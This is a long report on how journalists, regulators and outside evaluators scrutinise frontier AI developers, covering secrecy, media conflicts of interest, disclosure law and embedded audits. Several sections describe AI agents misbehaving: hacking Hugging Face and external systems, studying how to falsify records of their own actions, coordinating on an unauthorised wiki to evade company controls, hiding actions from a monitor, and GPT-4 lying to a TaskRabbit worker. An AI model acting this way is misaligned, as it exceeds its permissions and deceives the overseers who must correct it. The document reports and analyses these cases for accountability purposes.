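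| People who know | Chance that at least one tells a reporter, before the crackdown | After the crackdown |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 63% |
| 10 | 10% | 5% |

In this example, limiting knowledge to ten people protects the secret far better than frightening 200 people into silence. OpenAI's whole staff knew about the 2023 breach, but the public did not learn of it for more than a year. A problem known only to one small team might never become public.

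The five people wanted OpenAI to restrict access to its code and research, which is sensible when foreign governments want to steal them. But the same restrictions leave fewer employees who could notice a safety problem, and make it easier for investigators to identify anyone who reveals one. A developer could reduce this conflict between security and scrutiny by restricting designs and weights to the people who need them while telling all staff about incidents and test results.

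### Can outsiders interpret what they find?

Reporters can answer many important questions without technical training, such as when a company learned of an incident, whether it ran a test it had promised, and whether executives rejected a warning. Most of Reuters' findings about OpenAI's security were of this kind, including who could read the shared code and who had complained about it.

Astra was harder to report on because whether a new technique hides a model's reasoning depends on details that OpenAI treats as secret. Outside researchers can study what a released model writes, but they cannot easily tell what it has left out. When Pachocki called The Information's report confused, readers had little way to tell whether he was correcting an error or objecting to a fair summary.

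Reporters usually solve such problems by asking an expert, which can work even when a company guards its technology closely, as Theranos did. But reporters covering frontier AI may struggle to find an expert who is both well informed and free to talk. Many specialists work for a developer or one of its rivals, and some outside evaluators have signed confidentiality terms in return for access. Greenblatt, for example, helped METR read OpenAI's logs and later joined its staff. He told the Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters.

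Commercial secrecy limits reporting most when a safety problem is internal, technical and known to few people. Reporters have a better chance of covering a problem that affects someone outside the company, contradicts a public promise, or worries many employees.

### What does a stock-market listing add?

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026, valued at $1.5 trillion, according to WBUR's *Anthropic begins trading on the Nasdaq* (2026). OpenAI, which has not yet listed, filed confidentially for an IPO in June, when it said there were things it wanted to do that were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, *OpenAI files for IPO*, 2026). By December it was aiming to list in the first half of 2027, according to Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

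A company that sells shares to the American public must describe the main risks to investors. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported that these filled 93 of the document's 335 pages and included the possibility that models would resist shutdown or gain access to other companies' systems. Reuters had obtained a confidential version weeks earlier. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quoted Anthropic's admission that models may recognise when it is testing them, which limits its ability to judge their safety. The version Reuters saw did not include Anthropic's spending on safety research.

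Listed companies must also publish regular financial reports and must not mislead investors about anything material, meaning anything a reasonable investor would consider important. A company may mislead investors by warning that something "could" happen when it already has. In 2023, a federal appeals court let investors sue Facebook over its warning that outsiders might misuse users' data, because they alleged Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica had done so. Anthropic had announced its models' break-ins before it listed, so this rule would matter more for an incident it had kept quiet.

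Securities law doesn't require a company to publish every safety problem. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that silence alone does not violate the main rule against misleading investors, though a half-truth can. A small break-in may be immaterial to a company worth more than $1 trillion. Another rule requires listed companies to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, but it concerns attacks that endanger the company's own systems or data. The rule would probably not cover a company's model breaking into someone else's systems.

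Google's parent company, Alphabet, has been listed since 2004, and the public still learned of Gemini's break-ins from a newspaper.

Investors will have little power to demand more disclosure from Anthropic. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Shareholders could still propose that the company publish a safety report, as New York's comptroller did at Uber, but the co-founders could vote the proposal down.

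A stock market listing gives Anthropic's employees another form of protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from punishing staff who report suspected fraud against shareholders to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. An employee who thought Anthropic had lied to investors about a model's safety could use this protection, but not if she went to a reporter instead. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle newspaper, because the act does not cover leaks to the media.

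## How independent and how accurate is the press that covers AI companies?

Reporters who get past a developer's secrecy still work for publishers with interests of their own. Many publishers are suing AI developers, selling them articles, or both, and technology founders own some of the best-known American newsrooms. No published study appears to have measured how these ties affect coverage of AI, but research on car advertising gives some reason for concern.

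### Licensing deals

AI developers pay to use publishers' articles in chatbot answers and sometimes in model training. The Irish Times' *Media lost its first two battles with Big Tech* (2026) counted 18 such agreements for OpenAI and nine for Meta. Publishers typically also get links back to their sites and access to the developer's technology.

The sums can be large. The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-year AI deal with News Corp* reports that Meta will pay News Corp, the owner of the Wall Street Journal, up to $50 million a year, on top of an OpenAI deal worth more than $250 million over five years. Together, the deals are worth roughly $100 million a year, or $25 million a quarter. News Corp's latest quarterly revenue was $2.19 billion, according to Observer's *The Tech Titans and Billionaire Heirs Who Own America's Newsrooms* (2026), so the payments would be only about 1% of its revenue.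 But licensing articles that are already written costs very little, and the payments, before tax, would equal about a fifth of News Corp's $121 million income from continuing operations that quarter.

An editor might therefore worry that harsh coverage will hurt the publisher when its deal with an AI developer comes up for renewal. A fixed fee offers some protection until then, because the developer can't easily stop paying over one story. Payment by use offers less, because the developer's software selects which outlets to quote. Digiday reports that OpenAI pays the magazine publisher People Inc. a lump sum, while Microsoft pays it by use.

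Developers might also reward publishers for signing licensing deals. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) found that pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal received 48% more citations in ChatGPT than pages from other publishers, which the two firms presented as evidence of a reward. But those pages also received 46% more citations across all seven AI search platforms in the study, so OpenAI may have signed publishers that chatbots already cited more often. The study didn't examine what the publishers wrote about OpenAI.

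A deal can also put a newspaper's story about a developer inside that developer's own chatbot. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested how 21 models from seven companies discussed 206 negative news stories about those companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI tended to treat their own makers' controversies more favourably than other companies'. The researchers needed large statistical comparisons to find the pattern, so a reader of a single answer would probably miss it, and a reporter using a chatbot for background research could too.

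### Advertisers and car recalls

The closest evidence on whether such payments change coverage comes from American newspapers. *Advertising Spending and Media Bias* (Beattie, Durante and colleagues, 2021) examined how they covered car safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Recalls suit this question because the manufacturers who advertise want as little coverage as possible, while readers who own the cars need to know that their brakes may fail.

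Beattie and colleagues found that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by car manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years. The difference was especially large for severe recalls. It was smaller where newspapers competed with each other for readers, and larger where online platforms competed with them for advertising. The study also found suggestive evidence that reduced coverage led to more road deaths.

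Competition between news outlets should limit bias in coverage of AI, because an outlet that ignores an incident at OpenAI can expect its rivals to report it. But publishers also compete with chatbots. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026) describes publishers losing readers and advertising as chatbots answer questions from their articles. A publisher with less advertising has a greater need for licensing fees from AI companies.

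A recall is also public from the start, so researchers can see which newspapers left it out. Outsiders don't see an editor's decision not to spend three months investigating a developer that pays the news company. Any effect of such payments on investigations could be larger than the effect on recall coverage and much harder to measure.

Researchers could at least test whether signing a deal with OpenAI changes how an outlet covers incidents that developers announce to everyone at once, such as the six that OpenAI published in September 2026. They could use the difference-in-differences method from the newspaper-closure studies. This would involve measuring how each outlet's coverage of OpenAI's incidents changed after the deal, and comparing that with the change in its coverage of similar incidents at Anthropic over the same period.

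### Lawsuits

Publishers that sue developers have the opposite interest. Press Gazette, a trade publication, counted around a dozen claims against OpenAI between late 2023 and May 2026. In one, nine American regional newspapers are together seeking more than $10 billion. A publisher that accuses OpenAI of taking its property may welcome stories that make the company look reckless in other ways.

The New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over copyright. Its publisher, A. G. Sulzberger, told a 2026 industry congress that the profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" about abuses by AI companies, according to the Reuters Institute's *New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger*. In India, NDTV, the Hindustan Times and The Indian Express asked in January 2025 to join a copyright case against OpenAI. All three have covered the company's incidents.

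The table combines Press Gazette's lists of deals and lawsuits with stories these publishers have broken.

| Publisher | Has a deal with | Is suing | Reporting on AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp (Wall Street Journal) | OpenAI, Meta | Perplexity | Tumbler Ridge account, Gemini's break-ins |
| The New York Times | Amazon | OpenAI, Microsoft, Perplexity | The 2023 breach at OpenAI |
| Vox Media | OpenAI | Cohere | OpenAI's exit agreements |
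| Reuters | Meta, Microsoft | None listed | DseWiki |
| Axios | OpenAI | None listed | Unreleased models that were hard to control |

The Journal and Axios both published damaging stories about OpenAI while their owners had deals with it. Vox exposed OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024, and Vox's parent company announced a deal with OpenAI later that month, so a critical story does not necessarily prevent a deal. The Times had a financial reason to embarrass OpenAI when it revealed the 2023 breach, but OpenAI had told its staff about the breach.

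These cases show that publishers with conflicts of interest can still report accurately, but not how many stories those publishers passed over. All five publishers are large or well known, and a struggling regional newspaper might find it harder to risk losing a licensing fee.

### Owners

In April 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about technology and business. OpenAI (2026) promised that the show would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. In the same announcement, it said the show would sit under Chris Lehane in OpenAI's strategy organisation and that the show's team would help with OpenAI's marketing. The show is also winding down its advertising business, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*, so it will depend more on OpenAI for money. Sam Altman said he didn't expect the hosts "to go any easier on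 us", according to Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026). Even if he is right, TBPN is not independent of OpenAI, because OpenAI owns it and pays its staff.

Ownership by a founder is less direct. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, has owned The Washington Post since 2013. Folkenflik (2025), in *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure*, found three editorials within two weeks that supported Bezos's financial interests without mentioning those interests. One argued that safety was a "phony excuse" for delaying self-driving cars in Washington. Less than three weeks earlier, Amazon's self-driving company, Zoox, had named the city as its next market.

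The Post's news reporters continued to disclose Bezos's interests routinely, so the problem was in the opinion section. Little evidence suggests that the purchase made the newspaper's coverage of Amazon more favourable. Weitz, Johren and colleagues (2019), in *The Bezos-Gate*, used The New York Times and The Guardian as a baseline and found that positive sentiment in the Post fell after Bezos bought it. They warned that their data were limited. Measuring tone also can't show whether some stories were never written.

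Reporters may also go easy on an owner without being told to. One Post employee told the Columbia Journalism Review that they tended "to do less critical thinking about Amazon" than about Facebook, Google or Walmart, because they were grateful for a job that Bezos's money had made possible. The magazine found no evidence that the Post had deliberately favoured Amazon in the story it was examining.

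An owner can also weaken scrutiny by cutting the budget. The Post laid off more than 300 journalists in February 2026. In Talking Biz News' *The truth about covering Amazon for Washington Post*, a journalist who had covered Amazon there said the newspaper's leaders never explained why they had slashed technology coverage. The Post had lost $100 million the year before, which may fully explain the cuts, but the cuts still left fewer reporters to investigate technology companies, including Amazon.

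Skydance, the media company run by David Ellison, now controls both CBS News and CNN. His father, Larry Ellison, co-founded Oracle, which supplies computing power to AI developers. Elon Musk, whose companies include the developer of Grok, has reportedly invested about $1 billion in Skydance. TheWrap's *What Elon Musk's Skydance Bet Really Means* found no sign that Musk had gained authority over Skydance's journalism, and noted that the Ellisons and one investment firm held all the voting shares when the company completed its latest takeover. Journalists at both outlets still have to cover people who partly own their employer.

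### Grants and fellowships

In autumn 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to non-profits that criticised it. OpenAI then complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, explained that the money came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places early-career reporters in newsrooms. One of Tarbell's funders, the Future of Life Institute, warns about the risks of AI and was among the organisations in the story. NBC quietly added a disclosure to the article.

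Readers should have known about the funding from the start. But Tani wrote that OpenAI was frustrated with the funding, not the reporting. The conflict of interest is therefore no evidence that NBC got the facts wrong. Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and people at several host newsrooms said their own editors supervised the fellows.

A funder can influence coverage without seeing a draft. If donors worried about AI risk pay for ten extra reporters to cover AI, newspapers will probably publish more stories about AI risk, even if every article is accurate and reporters choose their own subjects. Tarbell says it selects fellows for their journalism and knowledge of AI, not their opinions. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists about a dozen past and present funders, several of which focus on AI safety.

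OpenAI also funds journalism. In a September post, OpenAI (2026) describes its support for training and technology at local newspapers, more than 400 free subscriptions for two journalism schools, and a programme that has reached over 165 newsrooms abroad. The company has also paid for new local newsrooms at Axios, an idea that won over Lehane, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

Some of this support reaches investigative reporters. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, joined a fellowship programme backed by OpenAI and Microsoft and planned to test an AI system for sorting tips from the public, according to the Lenfest Institute, which runs the programme. ProPublica intended to protect sources' anonymity, but an OpenAI employee with a tip about the company might still hesitate if she knew that OpenAI had helped to pay for the system.

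When a news outlet discloses its ties to a company it covers, readers can take them into account. Axios listed its own deal with OpenAI among the company's other journalism deals in *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026).

### Access to executives

Reporters need exclusive stories, and companies decide who gets their interviews and early announcements. In *Meet the Press* (2022), Call, Emett and colleagues surveyed 462 financial journalists and interviewed 18 of them. The journalists considered holding companies to account one of their most important aims, but said they often faced negative consequences for unfavorable articles about a company.

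Almost 80% of the journalists surveyed said exclusive content was very important to how well they did their job, and more than 60% were very likely to have private phone calls with managers, according to Talking Biz News. A company can therefore punish a reporter by giving its next interview to a rival reporter. The survey shows that journalists experience this pressure but doesn't measure how often it changes what they write.

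The pressure may be stronger in AI because there are so few leading developers. If one of them stops cooperating with a reporter who covers frontier AI, she may lose a large part of her beat, whereas a retail reporter in the same position would still have dozens of other companies to write about.

Early access gives reporters a reason to stay on good terms with a company, even if the company never threatens to withdraw it. Suppose a developer publishes a 150-page system card with a new model at ten in the morning. A reporter who received it two days earlier under embargo can publish a careful story at ten. A reporter who wasn't invited must choose between quickly summarising the company's blog post and publishing a better story the next day, when fewer people will read it.

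On the other hand, reporters can do some of their best work without the company's help, as Reuters did with the DseWiki story.

### A false alarm about spy chips

An independent reporter can still be wrong. In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on circuit boards made for Supermicro, an American server company. It said the chips had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon, and cited 17 unnamed sources.

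Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied Bloomberg's story in unusual detail. American and British security agencies said they had no reason to doubt the denials. An outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious chips, and nobody has publicly produced one. Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware specialist quoted in the story, said afterwards that the attack it described made little sense to him. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a follow-up in 2021, but no other news organisation has confirmed the central claim.

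If all seventeen sources learned of the chips from the same person, they count for little more than one source. A physical chip would have been much stronger evidence, because outside engineers could have examined it.

The story had consequences despite the denials. Supermicro's share price fell by about 40% on the day it appeared.

### A missed problem at Theranos

The press made the opposite error with Theranos before the Wall Street Journal exposed it. In June 2014, Fortune put Elizabeth Holmes on its cover and reported that the company offered more than 200 blood tests without a syringe. The writer, Roger Parloff, had relied on the company's answers about a technology that outsiders weren't allowed to examine.

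That December, a mostly admiring profile in The New Yorker called Holmes's explanation of the process "comically vague" and quoted scientists who wanted published data. The profile didn't show that anything was wrong, but the passage struck John Carreyrou as odd, and he began investigating after a tip early the following year. Even a favourable article can therefore help later reporters if it includes some scepticism.

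False alarms are easier to count than missed problems. If a newspaper wrongly accuses a company, the company will complain, as Supermicro did, but a company whose problems go unnoticed has every reason to keep quiet. Critics who judge reporters only by their known mistakes will therefore conclude that the press is too suspicious, whether or not it is. The rates of false alarms and missed problems can also differ. A newsroom that publishes every rumour will miss few problems but accuse many innocent companies. The model of developers, users and media combined both rates in a single accuracy figure, q.

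### Misreading a test of GPT-4

In March 2023, OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 described a test by the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. In the test, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

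Many news stories implied that GPT-4 had thought of this plan and carried it out alone. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, compared the coverage with a fuller account from the testers. She found that a person had given the model far more guidance than either GPT-4's system card or the news stories suggested. A researcher had also operated the web browser, which the model couldn't do itself.

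The model did write the lie, so the test was still worth reporting. But the same section of the card said that early tests had found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown without human help. Stories that left this out presented one worrying step in an assisted test as evidence of an ability the testers had not found.

OpenAI's short description was partly to blame. A reporter who read the card carefully would have seen the overall finding, but she would have had to ask the testers how much help the model had received.

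### Reducing errors

Original documents help reporters avoid both false alarms and missed problems, but they take time to obtain and can expose the person who supplied them. If only six employees opened a file, publishing it narrows the company's search for the source to those six. A reporter can protect the source by describing the file instead, but readers then cannot check her interpretation.

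Outside experts can recognise an implausible claim or an ordinary result that sounds alarming. But showing them a confidential document exposes it to more people, and finding an expert with no ties to the company may take days. Consulting an expert also helps only if their advice can change the story. Fitzpatrick's doubts did little for Bloomberg's readers, who learned of them only after publication.

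Giving the company time to reply can catch mistakes that neither documents nor experts reveal, because the company may hold the only complete record. People disagree about how much it should see in advance, as OpenAI's complaint about the wiki story shows. A long deadline also lets a company announce the news first or look for the source. Two days might be enough to check a date, but checking a claim about thousands of log entries could take a week. A shorter deadline is easier to justify if people are in immediate danger.

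Visible corrections embarrass a newsroom, and a company may use them to dismiss the rest of its reporting. In December 2015, Parloff published a long account of how Theranos had misled him and admitted that he had failed to press the company on evasive answers. Readers could see which claims had been wrong and why. When the Post added Amazon's donation to its editorial on the White House ballroom, it didn't tell readers about the change, so people who had read the first version wouldn't know what it had left out.

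## Can regulators and independent evaluators do what journalism does?

Regulators and independent evaluators can obtain evidence about frontier AI that reporters rarely see, but they publish much less of what they learn. Regulators keep most incident reports confidential. Independent evaluators, the outside bodies that a developer gives access to non-public information, usually accept limits on what they study and publish.

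| | Journalists | Regulators | Independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Sources, leaks and public traces | Reports that the law requires, and documents they demand | Internal models, logs and staff, as agreed with the developer |
| Legal power | None | Can investigate, fine or sue | None beyond the agreement |
| Choice of question | Their own | Limited to what the law covers | Usually agreed with the developer |
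| Freedom to publish | Wide | Often bound by confidentiality | Subject to redactions, and sometimes to approval |
| Speed | Days to months | Days for an incident report, months or years for a case | Days for a narrow question, months for a full investigation |
| Who pays | Readers, advertisers, owners and donors, and sometimes AI developers | Taxpayers | Donors, or in some cases the developer |

### Incident reports in Europe

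Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI has signed all of it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, not to the public.

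The DseWiki incident did not fit cleanly into either category. Anyone could edit the site, so agents that posted there had not necessarily broken into anything, although one security researcher called it a hacking attempt. Nobody seems to have been hurt, and the damage to a nearly abandoned website would be hard to call serious. The incident mattered mainly as a warning, because agents had found a place outside the company to exchange ways of avoiding its controls. The code's deadlines, however, apply to harm that has already happened.

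OpenAI reported the wiki to the European Commission, but the Commission would not say when, so outsiders can't tell whether officials heard about it before the journalists did.

Another gap is that both deadlines start only when the developer becomes aware of the incident. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had hacked external systems in January. The Standard reports that the company had reviewed 141,006 test sessions in July but missed the set containing this case, which it found in August. Even if the incident counted as a serious breach, the five-day period would have started about seven months after it happened. These deadlines can't speed up detection, and a company that never checks its records won't find incidents to report.

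### California's SB 53

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required frontier developers to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
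- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth category could plausibly have covered DseWiki. OpenAI would have had to decide whether agents sharing tips on a wiki made such an incident materially more likely, and it could reasonably have concluded that they did not.

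California's public records law does not apply to these reports, so a reporter can't request them. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymised annual summary that combines the reports. Readers might learn that developers had reported six incidents, but not which developers, or whether one of them was responsible for five. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office, so a website owner who finds an agent's posts can send them there as well as to a newspaper.

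SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value when it went public. An official finding that a company had misled the public would probably cost it more than the fine in lost customers and staff.

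The ban covers far fewer statements than a newspaper can challenge. A developer that falsely claimed its chatbot never gave teenagers dangerous dieting advice might violate consumer law, but it would not break the ban, because the claim is not about catastrophic risk. A developer that said nothing about an incident would not break the ban either, unless its silence made another of its statements misleading.

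Regulators can still go further than reporters once they decide to act. California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI and the press had described far fewer. The figure is an allegation, and the state may count incidents differently from OpenAI, but a lawsuit can force the company to hand over the underlying records. As with Uber, the court case could give reporters more information than their own sources did.

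### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI let outside investigators examine the Hugging Face attack within weeks. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR and Redwood published the same report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), though some news accounts describe two separate ones. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that the report is 91 pages long, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own account.

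The investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, which the researchers who discovered DseWiki never had. They found that agents had studied how to falsify records of their own actions, and that roughly 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, all small experiments.

They could also check whether OpenAI had given them everything relevant. They picked 100 random messages from the agents' message board and searched the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. A reporter with a leaked folder can seldom tell what is missing from it.

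The first set of transcripts was much less complete. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and added a set of 1,196 transcripts that overlapped with the first. The investigators then revised the report substantially. If OpenAI had refused, they could have complained about the gaps but could not have made the company fill them.

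OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The questions did not cover whether similar incidents had happened before, how training had produced the behaviour or how well OpenAI had investigated the attack. The Wall Street Journal reports that the scope caused friction inside OpenAI, where one executive wanted to protect the company's intellectual property and Tomek Korbak feared that METR would see too little.

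Because the investigators had agreed to leave out earlier incidents, they did not follow a lead that any reporter who noticed it could have pursued. In a footnote, METR mentions that several OpenAI researchers said the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026. The DseWiki posts, which Reuters revealed nine days after METR's report came out, also began in May. The footnote doesn't name the wiki, and the researchers may have had other boards in mind.

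OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, except for the scope and terms of the work. It let the investigators quote only 30 excerpts of the agents' reasoning verbatim. Their private report had more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others. METR stated that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This gives readers some protection, because they know that someone who saw the missing material thought it unimportant.

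METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. That is small compared with the roughly $71 million in funding commitments that METR had raised in six months, according to its *Updates*. METR's dependence on developers' goodwill is harder to dismiss. It acknowledged that it needs good working relationships with developers, and that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in. These concerns affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. Financial journalists face much the same pressure when they depend on executives for interviews.

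The volume of evidence was another problem, because many transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. The agents made mistakes that people did not notice for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis but could not rule this out. Reporters who obtained the same transcripts would need similar help, and few newsrooms could afford it.

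The investigators published about six weeks after the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a full inquiry that covers the causes in training could take weeks or months. Reuters and the researchers who found the wiki published within two weeks of the discovery, but they had a simpler question.

### What may evaluators publish?

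Developers' agreements with evaluators differ widely in how much the evaluators may tell the public. In a separate exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood tested the system that monitors the company's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describe the broader rights that Anthropic gave METR in October.

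| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | OpenAI: monitoring pilot | Anthropic: METR's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Three people for six days | Two people for three weeks | Six people |
| Access | Data supplied on request, and conversations with nine researchers | Internal code, documents and some staff | Broadly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have |
| Published | A 91-page report | A broad summary of a 61-page internal report | METR's own assessments, without prior approval |
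| Can they tell readers about redactions? | Yes, and say whether important material is missing | Not independently | Yes, and say whether they agree with them |

The monitoring pilot found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it uses, but the independent evaluators had not verified this, so the public has only the company's word for the fixes.

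Anthropic's agreement is the most generous of the three, but it applies only to METR. Anthropic divides its evaluators into three levels, and those at the lowest, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, need its permission to publish. Even METR can't publish certain details of model architecture, and Anthropic has told employees not to share information about architecture with METR because it might leak. This is a reasonable precaution against rivals, but architecture can matter to safety. The dispute over OpenAI's Astra, for example, was about whether a new design hid a model's reasoning. METR could measure how often Anthropic's monitors catch a model misbehaving, but it might struggle to find out why a new design had made the monitors less effective.

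Unlike reporters, evaluators can check a company's redactions against the secret material itself. In October 2025, METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, including the parts withheld from the public, and judged the redactions justified on balance. Anyone who sees only the published version has to guess whether a missing passage protects a trade secret or conceals a bad result.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a further round of assessments by four organisations. Six people from the Apollo Research team behind *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) will spend four months inside the company, and Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of how models behave. METR will study one large training run, and Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

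Under an unusual restriction quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. A reporter doesn't need OpenAI's confirmation. Reuters' sources said OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks, and an evaluator on Apollo's terms could not have published that on their word alone.

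Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argued that the new agreements fell short, partly because OpenAI will choose which staff some evaluators can interview. The article discloses that Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the published terms support this criticism. Thezvi welcomed the agreements but noted that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Journalists can sometimes check this from public documents, as Obsolete did with Anthropic's commitments.

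### Four levels of assurance

The word "audit" can describe anything from a short test to a permanent presence inside a company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work if developers adopted the proposal.

Take a developer's claim that none of its models broke into an outside system last year. The levels would let an outsider verify roughly the following:

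- **AAL-1:** The auditor examines a particular system and relies heavily on information from the company. She could confirm that the records she received show no break-in, but not that she received all of them.
- **AAL-2:** She sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers the organisation as a whole. She could check how staff look for break-ins and whether they include models that only employees use.
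- **AAL-3:** She takes still less for granted across the company's systems and procedures. She could have good reason to believe that staff had not overlooked a break-in, but a determined company might still deceive her.
- **AAL-4:** She can rule out significant deception, so the public could rely on the claim even if it distrusted the developer.

Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level that existing audits had reached. They recommended it for frontier AI in general and proposed AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the two highest levels, which need new technical methods as well as more access. METR's agreement with Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than the earlier exercises at OpenAI, because it covers the company's practices as well as its models.

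At the lower levels, an auditor can miss whatever the company has missed. METR published a review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. An early version of that model had hacked external systems two months earlier, but METR could not have considered this because Anthropic didn't discover it until August.

Audits may also go out of date within weeks if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state its assumptions and to lapse when they no longer hold. Otherwise, a developer could keep quoting a favourable audit of a system it had since changed.

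### How reporting and official scrutiny support each other

Compulsory disclosure gives reporters something to check, and public disclosure can also affect news coverage and share prices. In *Pollution as News* (1995), James Hamilton studied the first national release of figures from the US Toxics Release Inventory, in June 1989. Newspapers were more likely to write about companies that had reported more pollution. Shares in companies on the register also did worse when the figures came out than movements in the wider market would have predicted.

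Officials collected the numbers, reporters picked out the worst polluters, and shareholders lost money. The fall in share prices shows that investors learned something new from the figures, although every company on the register already knew its own emissions. It doesn't show how much the newspapers contributed, because investors could read the figures for themselves.

Incident reports to the EU and California can't have this effect while they remain confidential. A public register could list each incident's date, the date of discovery and whether it affected an outsider, without revealing how a model works. A reporter who found an agent's traces on somebody's website could then check whether the incident was listed, and a missing entry would itself be newsworthy. The register would depend on developers' honesty, as the pollution register does, but a false entry would be easier to expose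 than an undisclosed incident.

Developers' published frameworks already give reporters some claims to test. SB 53 requires large developers to follow these frameworks, which also raises C, the extra harm a company suffers when a reporter exposes a broken promise it had hidden.

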